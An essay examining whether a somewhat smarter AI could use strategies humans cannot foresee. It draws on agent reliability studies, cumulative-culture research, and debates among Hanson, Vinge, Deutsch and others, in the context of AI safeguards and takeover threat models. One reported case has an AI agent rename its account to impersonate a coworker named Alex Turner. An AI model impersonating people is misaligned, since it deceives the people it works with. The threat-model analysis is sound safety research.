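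In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found a steeper decline when models had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-link chains. For 16-link chains, *p*^*n* predicts 76%, but the model completed only 13%. Across all the tasks, *p*^*n* fitted better than two other curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, performance stayed high and then fell suddenly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports an even sharper drop for GPT-4o Mini, which solved every problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. Both studies used mostly older models.

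These sudden drops occur when a task becomes too long for a model, even if it can do every step separately. According to *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), models fail at long arithmetic procedures mainly because they leave steps out, and less often because they get the arithmetic wrong.

### Repairing mistakes

The formula *p*^*n* assumes that one mistake is fatal, but an agent that can notice and repair mistakes may complete a long plan even if it makes many. Language-model agents have often missed chances to repair theirs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the agents had received or produced evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The sample included only failures, so it cannot show how often agents recover.

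Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

People can also correct an agent's errors by checking its work from outside. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave a small language model the strategy and asked it for one move at a time. For each move, they collected answers until one had at least three more votes than any other. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

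If only two answers compete and errors are independent, a vote that requires a lead of *k* picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

With *p* at 99%, a lead of three reduces the error rate to about one in a million, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four gives a 99% chance. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so checking can make very long plans practical.

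A weaker agent can therefore sometimes match a stronger one's reliability by checking its work more often. But voting does not help if the agent usually gets a step wrong or if nobody has already divided the task into manageable steps, and it works badly when the agent keeps making the same mistake.

### Longer plans and foresight

A plan that becomes possible only because an agent makes fewer mistakes usually goes unpredicted. A museum's head of security may know that a thief could get in by completing 200 steps without an error, but ignore the plan because a thief who succeeds at 99% of steps would have only a 13% chance. A thief who succeeds at 99.9% of steps would get in about four times out of five. The head of security knew about the plan but misjudged its chances, and she could guard against this mistake by asking which plans would work if the thief never made an error.

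People can also fail to think of a long plan because there are too many to look through. If an agent has ten choices at each step, there are 100 possible two-step plans and 10^200 possible 200-step plans. But an agent that carries out plans reliably may not be good at finding them. Sinha and colleagues gave their models the plan, and Meyerson and colleagues gave theirs the strategy, so neither experiment shows that a more reliable model would have thought of something new.

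Reliability may create new kinds of strategy mainly by helping an agent learn. Many discoveries require a long series of experiments, and an agent that could reliably complete such a series might learn facts that nobody else knew. It could then use those facts in strategies that others would not recognise, just as people in the tenth century would not have recognised an air conditioner.

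## What accumulated knowledge contributed to human power

An agent can use facts its opponents don't know without discovering them all itself. A refrigeration engineer relies on the work of thousands of people and could not have redone it alone. In cumulative culture, knowledge and technique grow over generations beyond what one individual could invent. This supports a serious objection to premise 3, which attributes humans' extra classes of strategy to the cognitive difference between humans and chimpanzees.

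The objection to crediting better brains for human power is that most of the power came hundreds of thousands of years after the brains did. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and its brain has been about its present size for most of that time. For nearly all of it, people lived in small bands by hunting and gathering. Farming is about 12,000 years old, writing about 5,000 and the steam engine about 300. Human power grew fastest in the last three centuries, when brains hardly changed.

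The history of toolmaking fits the objection fairly well. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) dates the earliest use of stone flakes to about 3.4 million years ago and the first hand axes to about 1.8 million. The next major technique, in which toolmakers prepared a stone core before striking flakes from it, dates from only about 200,000 years ago. The pace then picks up, with barbed bone harpoon points and shell ornaments appearing between 90,000 and 65,000 years ago, and kits with needles, drills and throwing sticks between 45,000 and 35,000 years ago.

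But early humans were less ordinary than the objection suggests. By about 300,000 years ago, several human species were hunting big game, and there is evidence of wooden spears and of dwellings with hearths. No other ape has done anything similar.

A long delay also doesn't show that brains were unimportant. Suppose a people's stock of techniques doubles every 10,000 years. Over 300,000 years it grows about a billionfold, but only 0.003% of the final stock exists at the halfway point, and half of it dates from the last 10,000 years. Real growth was much less regular, but when existing techniques help people develop new ones, progress can be barely noticeable for a very long time.

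Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans to accumulate knowledge. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a 2025 review, reports archaeological evidence that chimpanzees have cracked nuts with stone hammers for over 4,000 years. In about the same period, people went from bronze tools to nuclear reactors. Time alone evidently doesn't make knowledge accumulate. Something about humans must also help, and premise 3 depends on what it is.

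### How accurately a culture must copy

One candidate is transmission fidelity, the probability *p* that a learner copies a skill correctly. Suppose each person who has a skill passes it to one learner. The inventor certainly has the skill, the next person has it with probability *p*, the one after that with probability *p*², and so on. The average number of holders is therefore

1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1 / (1 − *p*)

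That is 10 holders when *p* is 0.90, 20 when it is 0.95 and 100 when it is 0.99. Each holder has a chance to improve the skill or combine it with another, so a skill that dies out after 10 people gets a tenth as many chances as one that dies out after 100.

This formula is steep but has no threshold, and a single chain of learners always breaks eventually. A threshold appears when each holder has several learners. With two learners, each holder produces 2*p* new holders on average. If *p* is 0.45, that average is 0.9, and a new skill reaches only ten people on average before it disappears. If *p* is 0.55, the average is 1.1, and about a third of new skills will spread until no one is left to learn them. The threshold is at 2*p* = 1, and 2*p* plays the same role as *k* in Fermi's reactor.

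In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) had found with a mathematical model that a small gain in copying fidelity can greatly lengthen the time a skill survives in a population. Lewis and Laland tested whether longer survival would also make culture cumulative. Each of their simulated groups began with two of the ten basic skills that could be invented from scratch. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented a basic skill, combined two skills it had, modified one, or lost one. A high rate of loss represented poor copying.

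When losses made up more than half of all events, groups sometimes had no culture at all. When they made up exactly half, a little culture accumulated. The number, complexity and usefulness of skills rose sharply as the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, and at lower rates accumulation was almost inevitable.

The position of this threshold depends heavily on the model's design. Nearly every event that isn't a loss adds a skill, so a group's stock of skills tends to grow when losses make up less than half of events. Any store that people both add to and lose from will have such a threshold. The model can't show how close real species are to it, and nobody had measured the fidelity of different species when Lewis and Laland wrote. So the cognitive difference that took humans across the threshold could have been tiny or large.

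Lewis and Laland also found that the rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect on their overall measure of cumulative culture. Taken separately, the loss rate accounted for 75% of the variation in that measure and the rate of combination for 30%. Combination is powerful because the number of possible sets grows much faster than the number of skills. Ten skills can form 1,023 sets, counting each skill by itself, and twenty can form over a million. With the same loss rate, a culture could grow exponentially if its members often combined and modified skills, or level off if most of its new skills came from scratch.

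If real cultures work like this, a people can gain new classes of strategy without better inventors. But the model assumes that no one can invent a complex skill in one step. Lewis and Laland defend this assumption by noting that historians find few such inventions. It is reasonable for humans but might fail for an agent much better at inventing, so the simulations give little reason to think such an agent would also have to wait for a culture to accumulate.

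### Brains and culture growing together

Brains and culture may have partly caused each other, although the timing objection treats them as rival explanations. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation of 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals, over 200,000 generations, or about five to six million years. Individuals inherited a brain size and a tendency to learn either by themselves or from others.

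Larger brains raised the risk of death in this simulation. An individual with an empty brain of size 50 had a 25% risk of dying before reproducing. Filling that brain with useful knowledge reduced the risk to about 9% when the effect of knowledge on survival was set to a middling level. Knowledge could also increase the number of offspring, and it let a group support more people.

Fidelity in this model is the average share of another individual's knowledge that a learner picks up, so 0.85 means 85% on average. Knowledge can still grow because a learner occasionally ends up knowing more than the individual it learned from, and the next generation can choose to learn from that learner.

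When every individual in the model began as a social learner, large brains and social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded 85%. When every individual began by learning alone, which is closer to the likely starting point, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. Muthukrishna and colleagues attribute the difference to a fitness valley, in which a change is harmful before it becomes beneficial. When nobody knows much, social learners have little to copy and little use for a large brain, so individuals that learn alone do better. Social learning becomes useful only after individual learners have built up some knowledge, which is why, in the model, it is more likely to evolve along with large brains in species with clever ancestors.

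The near-100% figure is probably too high, because the researchers deliberately made social learning harder to evolve. Social learners risked missing a second round of learning that individual learners always got. Even so, the valley could explain why cumulative culture is rare despite being so useful, since a species could be close to having it and still get no benefit.

Once a species has crossed the valley, growing knowledge favours bigger brains, which can hold more knowledge. Human ancestors' brain size more than tripled over the last few million years, and if the model is right, culture caused part of that growth. If so, Yudkowsky's problem of dividing the credit for human achievements between brains and culture has no clean solution. The timing objection is correct in that brains alone didn't produce the steam engine, but the people who eventually built it may have had brains that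 evolved to learn from others.

Culture can also help people pass on knowledge more accurately without any change in their brains. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes how children in many hunter-gatherer societies learn by watching adults, who may slow down for them, while many herding peoples teach more explicitly. Compulsory schooling followed the Industrial Revolution. Improvements like these can help explain why knowledge grew much faster in recent centuries.

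But teaching takes time that a learner could have spent exploring. Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, gave simulated learners a fixed number of attempts to find rewards in a network, where the best rewards took the most steps to reach. After one round of teaching, only 5.75% of learners could reach a goal five steps away on their next attempt. When the task was too hard to master alone in the time available, generations that spent more of their attempts being taught eventually did better, while more exploration worked better on easier tasks. Faithful teaching therefore becomes more valuable as a culture accumulates harder skills.

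Fidelity doesn't have to mean exact imitation either. Truskanov and Prat's *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* argues that precise copying is fragile when conditions vary, and that learners may preserve a skill more reliably if they combine copying with trial and error. A cook who has only memorised the motions of making bread may fail with a different oven. This is a good reason to judge fidelity by whether the skill still works, though that standard makes it harder to separate copying from ordinary intelligence.

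### A puzzle box for three species

*Identification of the social and cognitive processes underlying human cumulative culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) tested which abilities make accumulation possible. The researchers gave the same kind of puzzle to 35 children aged three and four, 74 chimpanzees and about 20 capuchin monkeys, all working in groups. Pushing a door sideways released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and release a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still and release the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

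| Group | Time with the box | Reached the last stage | Got as far as the middle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 2.5 hours | 15 of 35 | 4 |
| Chimpanzees without a trained companion | 30 hours | 1 of 33 | 4 |
| Capuchins | 53 hours | none | 2 |

The remaining chimpanzees lived in groups where the researchers had trained one female to solve all three stages. Watching her didn't help the others much.

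The children worked on the box together. They taught one another 23 times, with instructions such as "push that button there", and gave away stickers they had won 215 times. The chimpanzees and capuchins did neither, and they copied one another's actions less often than the children did. Nine of the 15 children who reached the last stage had received teaching, compared with one of the other 20. All 15 had received teaching or gifts or had mostly matched what others did. Dean and colleagues also tested four other explanations, including theft of rewards and dominant animals keeping the box to themselves, and found little support for them. They concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity together made cumulative culture possible.

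The experiment did not fully support this conclusion, because nobody had checked whether children could solve the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020), in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, gave the same box to 35 children one at a time, for up to 20 minutes each. Nine of them reached the last stage, compared with 15 of those in groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The clearer difference was at the first stage, which 19 of the lone children failed to solve, compared with eight of those in groups. Being in a group may have helped mainly by encouraging children to try.

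How to interpret the original experiment therefore depends on what "cumulative" means. Reindl and colleagues distinguish two definitions. The process definition requires only that a skill improve as individuals pass it on and change it, while the product definition also requires a result that nobody could have reached alone. The puzzle box meets only the process definition.

The follow-up also unexpectedly supports premise 3. More than a quarter of the children tested alone, with no one to copy, solved in 20 minutes what only one of 33 chimpanzees had solved in 30 hours. Part of their advantage must therefore lie in individual ability or in what they already knew. The experiment can't separate these, because a four-year-old in England has grown up among doors, buttons and dials. Separating them would require testing a child raised without such things, as in Tomasello's desert island example.

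### Cumulative culture in other animals

Boyd and Richerson (1996) wrote that culture is common in animals but cumulative culture is rare, because most animal traditions consist of things each individual could learn for itself. They listed birdsong dialects, and perhaps some chimpanzee behaviours, as exceptions. Researchers have since proposed many more.

The most familiar example is Japanese macaques washing sweet potatoes. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* recounts how a young female called Imo began dipping potatoes in a stream in 1953. Within a decade, macaques were washing them repeatedly in seawater between bites, perhaps for the flavour, and by the 1980s some were digging pools where thieves would not see them. *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science* cites researchers who reviewed 50 years of this behaviour and concluded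 that the macaques have cumulative culture, "at least in a simple form".

Bighorn sheep have improved their migrations in a similar way. When people moved sheep into areas where earlier herds had died out, the sheep did not migrate at first. Over decades, their descendants travelled further and got better at reaching fresh grass high in the mountains.

These cases meet the process definition, but a single clever macaque might have invented pool-digging alone. Evidence that animals can meet the product definition is newer. The bumblebee study reports that bees learned a behaviour from others that was too complex for them to invent alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, chimpanzees watched others and learned a sequence of actions that none had worked out beforehand. This answers a common objection to earlier chimpanzee experiments, in which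 animals without a demonstrator usually invented the behaviour too. Both studies show that an animal can learn more from others than it would discover alone, which is necessary for cumulative culture, but neither shows a skill developing over many generations.

Improvements can also accumulate with very little intelligence. Pairs of homing pigeons fly fairly stable but inefficient routes, which get shorter when experimenters repeatedly replace the more experienced bird with a new one. Dalmaijer (2024) reproduced this in *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, using simulated birds that had a rough sense of where home was, remembered landmarks, stayed near their partner and avoided sharp turns. They could not communicate or judge whether a route was good. The newcomer had no old route to follow, so it tended to drift towards home and pulled its partner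 with it. Both then remembered a slightly straighter path.

The pigeons' improvement has a limit, because no route is shorter than a straight line. Reindl and colleagues mention a proposal that this limit may be a key difference between the pigeons and humans, and that human culture is distinctively open-ended. Better computers let people design even better ones, and also create new problems, such as how to secure a network. Dalmaijer's simulated birds could only get better at flying home. He adds that humans actively look for new problems and apply old solutions to them, while other animals rarely do.

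Open-endedness matters more to the chimpanzee argument than accumulation does. A culture can produce many new classes of strategy if it combines ideas from different areas, but none if it only perfects a route, however long it lasts. The ability to combine ideas may depend on the relational reasoning or larger capacity that psychologists find in individual humans. If so, premise 3 needs that cognitive difference as well as good copying. But the proposal is hard to test, since watching macaques for a few decades can't show what their culture would be like in 100,000 years.

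### What an observer of early humans could have foreseen

Suppose a visitor 100,000 years ago had tested individual humans and apes with something like Herrmann and colleagues' battery. The humans would probably have been much better at learning from a demonstration, but the visitor would not have inferred cities or particle physics from their scores. Measuring groups instead of individuals might not have helped, because new techniques were so rare that the visitor could easily have counted for a century and recorded none in either species. To predict that human knowledge would grow rapidly, the visitor would have needed a theory of how knowledge accumulates and a good estimate of how well humans copied one another. Even then, the visitor could not have predicted what humans would discover.

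The humans could not have foreseen it either. Like the tenth-century householder, they probably lacked the knowledge and not the brains.

People may use a strategy without understanding it. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, review experiments in which successive participants improve an object or a solution and pass it on. In some of these chains, results improved although the participants were wrong about why their changes worked, because they only had to copy whatever succeeded. Asking the cleverest member of such a group what the group will do next may reveal little, since the improvement comes from copying and selection rather than from anyone's plan.

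Premise 3 therefore holds mainly in the indirect form implied by Herrmann and Tomasello's theory, in which culture supplied most of the new strategies. This supports the idea that a small difference between minds can have enormous effects, but those effects took many generations and a whole population to produce. People usually encountered new inventions a few at a time and could learn how they worked.

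People outside a culture may encounter its inventions all at once. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they and the people living there had equally capable brains, but each side had accumulated techniques the other had never seen. A modestly smarter agent that worked alone and learned from human books would not start with a separate store of knowledge. A population of agents might build one quickly if they could copy knowledge directly from one another, as AI systems can.

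## Whether a step like the human one can happen again

Premise 4 of the chimpanzee argument is that a small step above humans could open new classes of strategy, as the step from chimpanzees to humans did. The only evidence of this kind comes from one lineage, which gained language, science and cumulative technology. That case can't show what would happen to a mind that already had them. Some critics think the human step was one of a kind, because it took minds from having no general understanding to having some. Defenders answer that minds with general understanding can still differ enormously, and that humans are probably among the least able of them.

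### Steps that happen only once

Vinding uses physics to argue that such a step can happen only once. Chimpanzees have no physical theories, whereas human theories already predict the motion of the planets so accurately that a smarter mind could improve those predictions only slightly. He makes much the same argument about biology, where somebody can discover evolution by natural selection only once. In technology, a new species might harvest more energy or store more records than humans do, but humans already increase the amount they harvest and store every year.

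This argument makes two claims. The first is that nobody can gain an ability for the first time twice, which is true by definition. The second is that humans already have at least some of every important ability. Only the second claim would undermine premise 4, and it is hard to check because a species that lacks an ability may not know the ability exists. Our ancestors before language could not have listed language among the things they lacked. But humans today can list a few of their own gaps, such as being unable to copy a skill directly from one brain to another.

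A slightly more accurate theory can also have large practical effects. By the late nineteenth century, Newton's theory predicted the planets' motions so well that its best-known error was in the orbit of Mercury, which drifted from the prediction by about an eightieth of a degree per century. Einstein's general relativity removed the error. By Vinding's measure this was a small refinement, but satellite navigation depends on relativity. Satellite clocks run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds, so a navigation system that ignored the difference would soon be useless.

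If Vinding is right, humans could understand a smarter agent's strategies once somebody explained them, because humans already have the general means of understanding. His argument therefore counts against the possibility of strategies that humans could not understand even after an explanation. It leaves open strategies that humans could understand but would not foresee, since having some science doesn't mean having thought of every plan or knowing every relevant fact.

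A more specific hypothesis is that language may explain most of the difference in power between humans and chimpanzees. On this view, humans are only about one and a half times as intelligent as chimpanzees, on some suitable scale, but they alone have an inborn ability to combine words into new sentences. This ability lets them exchange complicated ideas and build on what earlier generations knew. A lineage can acquire language only once, so if the hypothesis is right, AI systems might become geniuses by human standards, but the gap between them and humans would not resemble the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

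People who favour this hypothesis sometimes cite children who grew up among animals and apparently solved problems no better than animals do. Such reports are often unreliable, and the children had missed far more than language. The odd-one-out test is better evidence, and it counts against the hypothesis. Chimpanzees learn the test much more slowly than young children, which would be unlikely if they lacked little besides language. Language also seems to depend on memory and other abilities that can vary by degrees. If it does, a mind in which those abilities were stronger might use language to do things that humans can't.

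### What humans can already say about any mind

Even if a smarter mind had abilities that humans lack completely, humans might still know a good deal about it. Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer whom Vinding quotes, gives the example of a Matrioshka brain, a hypothetical computer built around a star to use all of its energy. Physics limits what it could compute. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one using the Sun's whole output could erase at most about 10⁴⁷ bits a second. Computers around neighbouring stars would have to wait years for each other's messages. Naam adds that game theory and evolutionary theory would apply to whatever competed for resources inside the machine.

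No chimpanzee knows anything comparable about a parliament. But knowing limits of this sort tells us little about what a mind will do within them, just as knowing a car's top speed doesn't tell you where the driver is going. Naam's argument rules out complete ignorance of a smarter agent, but it is compatible with all four grades of unforeseeable strategy.

Robin Hanson makes a stronger claim, that humans could understand how such minds work. In his 1998 comments on Vinge's Singularity, he observes that theories of language, logic and computation separate general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, from much more restricted ones. Humans, unlike goldfish, are general systems. The sciences of mind also give humans concepts for describing a "diverse zoo of possible minds", many of them more capable than ours. Hanson grants that the most competitive new minds may involve concepts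 nobody has yet, but he sees little reason to think nobody could explain them to us. He gives the example of how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) says he thinks humans can understand "just about anything important" if there are enough of them and they have enough time. Incomprehensible strategies would then be rare or unimportant. With too few people or too little time, a strategy could be one that nobody has conceived, or one that nobody would recognise until they had learned the missing concept. Hanson accepts this and expects predictions to fade gradually into a fog. He objects only to Vinge's image of an opaque wall.

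Vinge and Hanson ended up closer than they began. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, narrowed his claim to say that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found this hard to object to, and granted that future minds might have radically different styles of thought. He still disagreed about timing. He thought that in a billion years our descendants might well become very hard for us to imagine, but he saw no good argument that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman machine.

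Bostrom, who later compared Kanzi with Witten, also doubted in 1998 that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. In his comments on Vinge, he wrote that humans might be unable to imagine what living in a superintelligent agent's world would feel like, and that in this sense the agent could be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish. But he thought humans could still predict many aspects of its behaviour, especially if they knew its values.

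### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to think that no step like the human one remains. A computer with the right small set of basic operations can imitate any other computer, given enough time and memory. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation, and that human brains can therefore think anything an artificial mind can, subject only to limits of speed and memory. He adds that technology can remove those limits, since whatever makes an artificial mind faster could also speed up human thought.

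*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) suggests that other animals may be like adding machines and humans like digital computers. An adding machine can only add, however large it is. A digital computer descends from such machines but can run any program that fits in its memory. If so, premise 4 has a problem, because a universal computer can be surpassed only by a faster or larger one.

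Deutsch developed this view partly in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees. In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite*, Rees suggests that physical reality may involve concepts that humans are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism. In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, Deutsch replies that if human brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. The other possibility is that brains lack something no automation could supply. Part of the world would then be inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

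The first option ignores how long a computation takes. Deutsch himself acknowledged in an interview with Patel, *David Deutsch*, that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. With 30 cities there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. A cleverer method stores the best way of visiting each smaller group of cities and reuses the results. It takes about a trillion steps, so the same computer could finish in about 16 minutes.

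Both methods will run on any universal computer with enough memory, so universality doesn't distinguish a mind that has thought of the better method from one that hasn't. That difference could decide a contest between them, since the better method would be a strategy the slower mind had not conceived of.

Some strategies may also be too long to follow. A language model with 100 billion parameters does about 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. A person working with a pencil, doing one operation every five seconds without sleeping, would need about 30,000 years to produce one. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects more generally that nobody thinks all universal computers are equally capable, since real ones have limited speed and memory. Deutsch can reply that people will use computers too, but they may not catch up before their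 opponent acts.

The second option in Deutsch's reply to Rees depends on a claim about software. In the interview, Deutsch guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody made intricate changes to its neurons. If he is right, an ape already has nearly the hardware a human mind needs, yet it can't conceive of selling a forest. Universal hardware is evidently not enough for understanding everything, so having it doesn't show that humans can understand everything. Deutsch also has to show that the human program is a universal explainer, meaning that it can create an explanation of anything that has one.

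Deutsch has less support for this claim. A fact can be natural and still be beyond some minds, as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees create no explanations at all, so their limits aren't evidence about the limits of a mind that does. That may be true, but nobody has proved that a mind able to create some explanations can create them all. Deutsch says he only tentatively assumes that humans reached all the relevant kinds of universality in one jump.

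Patel raised a different doubt. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether such people could learn, let alone invent, the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, and compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn. The chimpanzee argument doesn't depend on who is right, because it concerns what any human could foresee, and the people who design safeguards can consult the best minds available.

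If Deutsch is right on every point, no strategy is incomprehensible in the strict sense. But his standard allows unlimited time, so a strategy that took humans a thousand years of study to understand would still count as comprehensible.

### Whether some ideas are closed to humans

Several philosophers deny that humans are universal explainers. They believe in cognitive closure, the view that some truths or concepts lie permanently beyond a given kind of mind. Boudry and colleagues describe the main arguments:

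- Jerry Fodor's is the most general. Any finite mind has a built-in structure, and that structure limits what it can represent, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think".
- Noam Chomsky holds that human scientific thought depends on an inborn faculty with a definite scope. He calls questions within its scope problems and questions outside it mysteries.
- Steven Pinker adds an argument from evolution. Natural selection doesn't pay for abilities that ancestors had no use for, and early humans did not need to understand the whole universe in order to have children.

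Colin McGinn goes further and names particular mysteries, such as consciousness and free will. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) reports that he defines a mind as closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. The limit must come from the mind itself, so our inability to observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe is not closure, because no other mind in our position could observe it either. McGinn thinks humans understand things by breaking them into simple parts that interact according to laws, as with atoms in a gas, and that this method cannot show them how consciousness arises from the brain.

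Closure would make incomprehensible strategies possible, but premise 4 also requires that the closed-off truths be useful and that an agent only slightly smarter than humans be able to grasp them. McGinn's examples don't obviously meet either condition. A true theory of consciousness, for instance, might not help anyone win a war. Fodor's argument applies to every finite mind, including the smarter agent's, and doesn't imply that a little more intelligence would let an agent understand much that we can't.

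Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn confuses two kinds of failure. People might be unable to find a true theory of something, or they might find one but be unable to grasp it intuitively. McGinn claims that people cannot find the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that people find the subject bewildering, which supports only the second kind of failure.

Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Anyone can count its corners and edges, even though nobody can picture it. Each corner has four coordinates that can be 0 or 1, which makes 2⁴, or 16, corners. Changing one coordinate takes you along an edge to another corner, so four edges meet at every corner. Each edge joins two corners, which makes 16 × 4 / 2, or 32, edges. Physicists similarly use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, although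 they find it very hard to make sense of.

An observer who wants to foresee a strategy needs the theory behind it more than an intuitive grasp. An engineer who can't picture a quantum state can still predict how a transistor will behave. Humans would be in serious trouble if they could not find the theory behind a strategy, but McGinn gives little reason to expect them to fail.

Boudry and colleagues also object that believers in closure consider only a single brain without tools. Geiger counters and radio telescopes let humans detect what their senses miss, and writing, mathematics and computers extend thought in a similar way. No single scientist understands everything about how the Higgs boson was detected, but the scientific community does. People can combine these aids in new ways, and nobody can list the aids they will invent later. Boudry and colleagues therefore say that anyone who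 calls a question an eternal mystery should show that no possible combination of tools would help.

They imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago and might have concluded that humans would never understand curved space-time, because their brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects at low speeds. The aliens would have been wrong, since humans later understood it with much the same brains. This is a strong reply to anyone who argues from the brain's origin that some things are permanently beyond human understanding. It is less reassuring about foresight, because the people the aliens met could not have foreseen any strategy that depends on modern physics.

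Boudry and colleagues accept that human understanding may have limits, but they expect progress to get harder rather than reach a point where it must stop. That is plausible for science. In a contest, though, an idea that takes too long to understand is almost as bad as one that can't be understood at all. A strategy that humans could understand after fifty years of collective effort would still surprise them next week. The burden of proof also shifts when the question is about safety. A philosopher may reasonably wait for proof that an idea is beyond human reach, but an engineer needs some reason to think that nobody will use it against the system in the meantime.

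### Following the steps and understanding the whole

Whether any strategy is incomprehensible depends partly on what counts as understanding it. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions written in Chinese by following a rule book. He carries out every step correctly but has no idea what the conversation is about. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* uses a similar example against Deutsch. A child in kindergarten could learn to carry out each operation in an advanced calculation, but would not know what it was for and could not work out a step they had forgotten.

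People who understand a plan as a whole can say what each part contributes and what would happen if it changed. An auditor might check 400 payments between companies, find every one legal and correctly recorded, and still not notice that together they give one investor control of a bank. She has followed every step, but she cannot recognise the plan until somebody tells her which companies have the same owner. She then understands it easily, which shows that she was able to comprehend it all along.

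Chess endings are a harder case. Computers have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves if the players ignore the fifty-move draw rule. A grandmaster can check that each move is legal but often can't say what it achieves. People know why the moves must win, since the computer worked backwards from every possible checkmate, but nobody has found a shorter explanation of the moves themselves.

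If understanding a strategy only requires following its steps, then a patient human with plenty of paper can understand any strategy that someone can write down, and Deutsch is close to right. If it requires seeing how the parts work together, some strategies may remain incomprehensible because no summary of them is short enough to hold in mind. How much this matters depends on the task. A mathematician can establish that a proof is correct by checking its lines, but an inspector judging whether a plan is dangerous has to see what it does as a whole, and checking that each step is permitted may not reveal that.

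### Minds only just able to build a civilisation

The best argument that minds can go well beyond the human level is bternarytau's argument from timing, according to which the people who started civilisation had close to the minimum intelligence needed to do so. Technology has since grown far faster than brains could evolve, so people today are probably close to that minimum too.

Deutsch disputes this account of human history. He holds that early humans had brains fully adequate for progress but made almost none for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed new ideas. In his view, brains evolved mainly to preserve what a group already knew, since innovations were too rare to benefit anyone in a typical generation. If so, humans could have built a civilisation earlier than they did, and by the time they built one they may have been well above the minimum ability it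 required.

Deutsch offers little direct evidence that prehistoric cultures were so oppressive, and slow accumulation could have produced the same long period of little change. But he is probably right that brains were ready early. People in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began farming independently within several thousand years of one another, although some of those populations had been separate for tens of thousands of years. It would be odd if each had evolved the necessary intelligence at about the same time. A warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age is a more likely cause.

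This weakens the timing argument only a little. Even if the first *Homo sapiens* could have built a civilisation, 300,000 years is about a twentieth of the time since the human and chimpanzee lines split. On that scale, humans still began building one soon after they became able to.

A mind can also be universal while being near the minimum. ENIAC, completed in 1945, was one of the first general-purpose electronic computers and is now one of the least powerful ever built. It did about 5,000 additions a second. The fastest supercomputers do more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, so one second of their work would have taken ENIAC over six million years. With enough memory and time, ENIAC could in principle have done any of it. Later computers were the same kind of machine, but their speed made many uses practical that would have been hopeless on ENIAC.

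The timing argument therefore removes the idea that human intelligence is near the top of the scale as one reason for doubting premise 4. It doesn't show that the next small improvement would make a new class of strategy possible, and it doesn't rule out any of the four grades of unforeseeable strategy. Minds might improve for a long time by becoming faster and more reliable, and produce mostly strategies that humans had thought of but could not carry out.

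### Copying without loss

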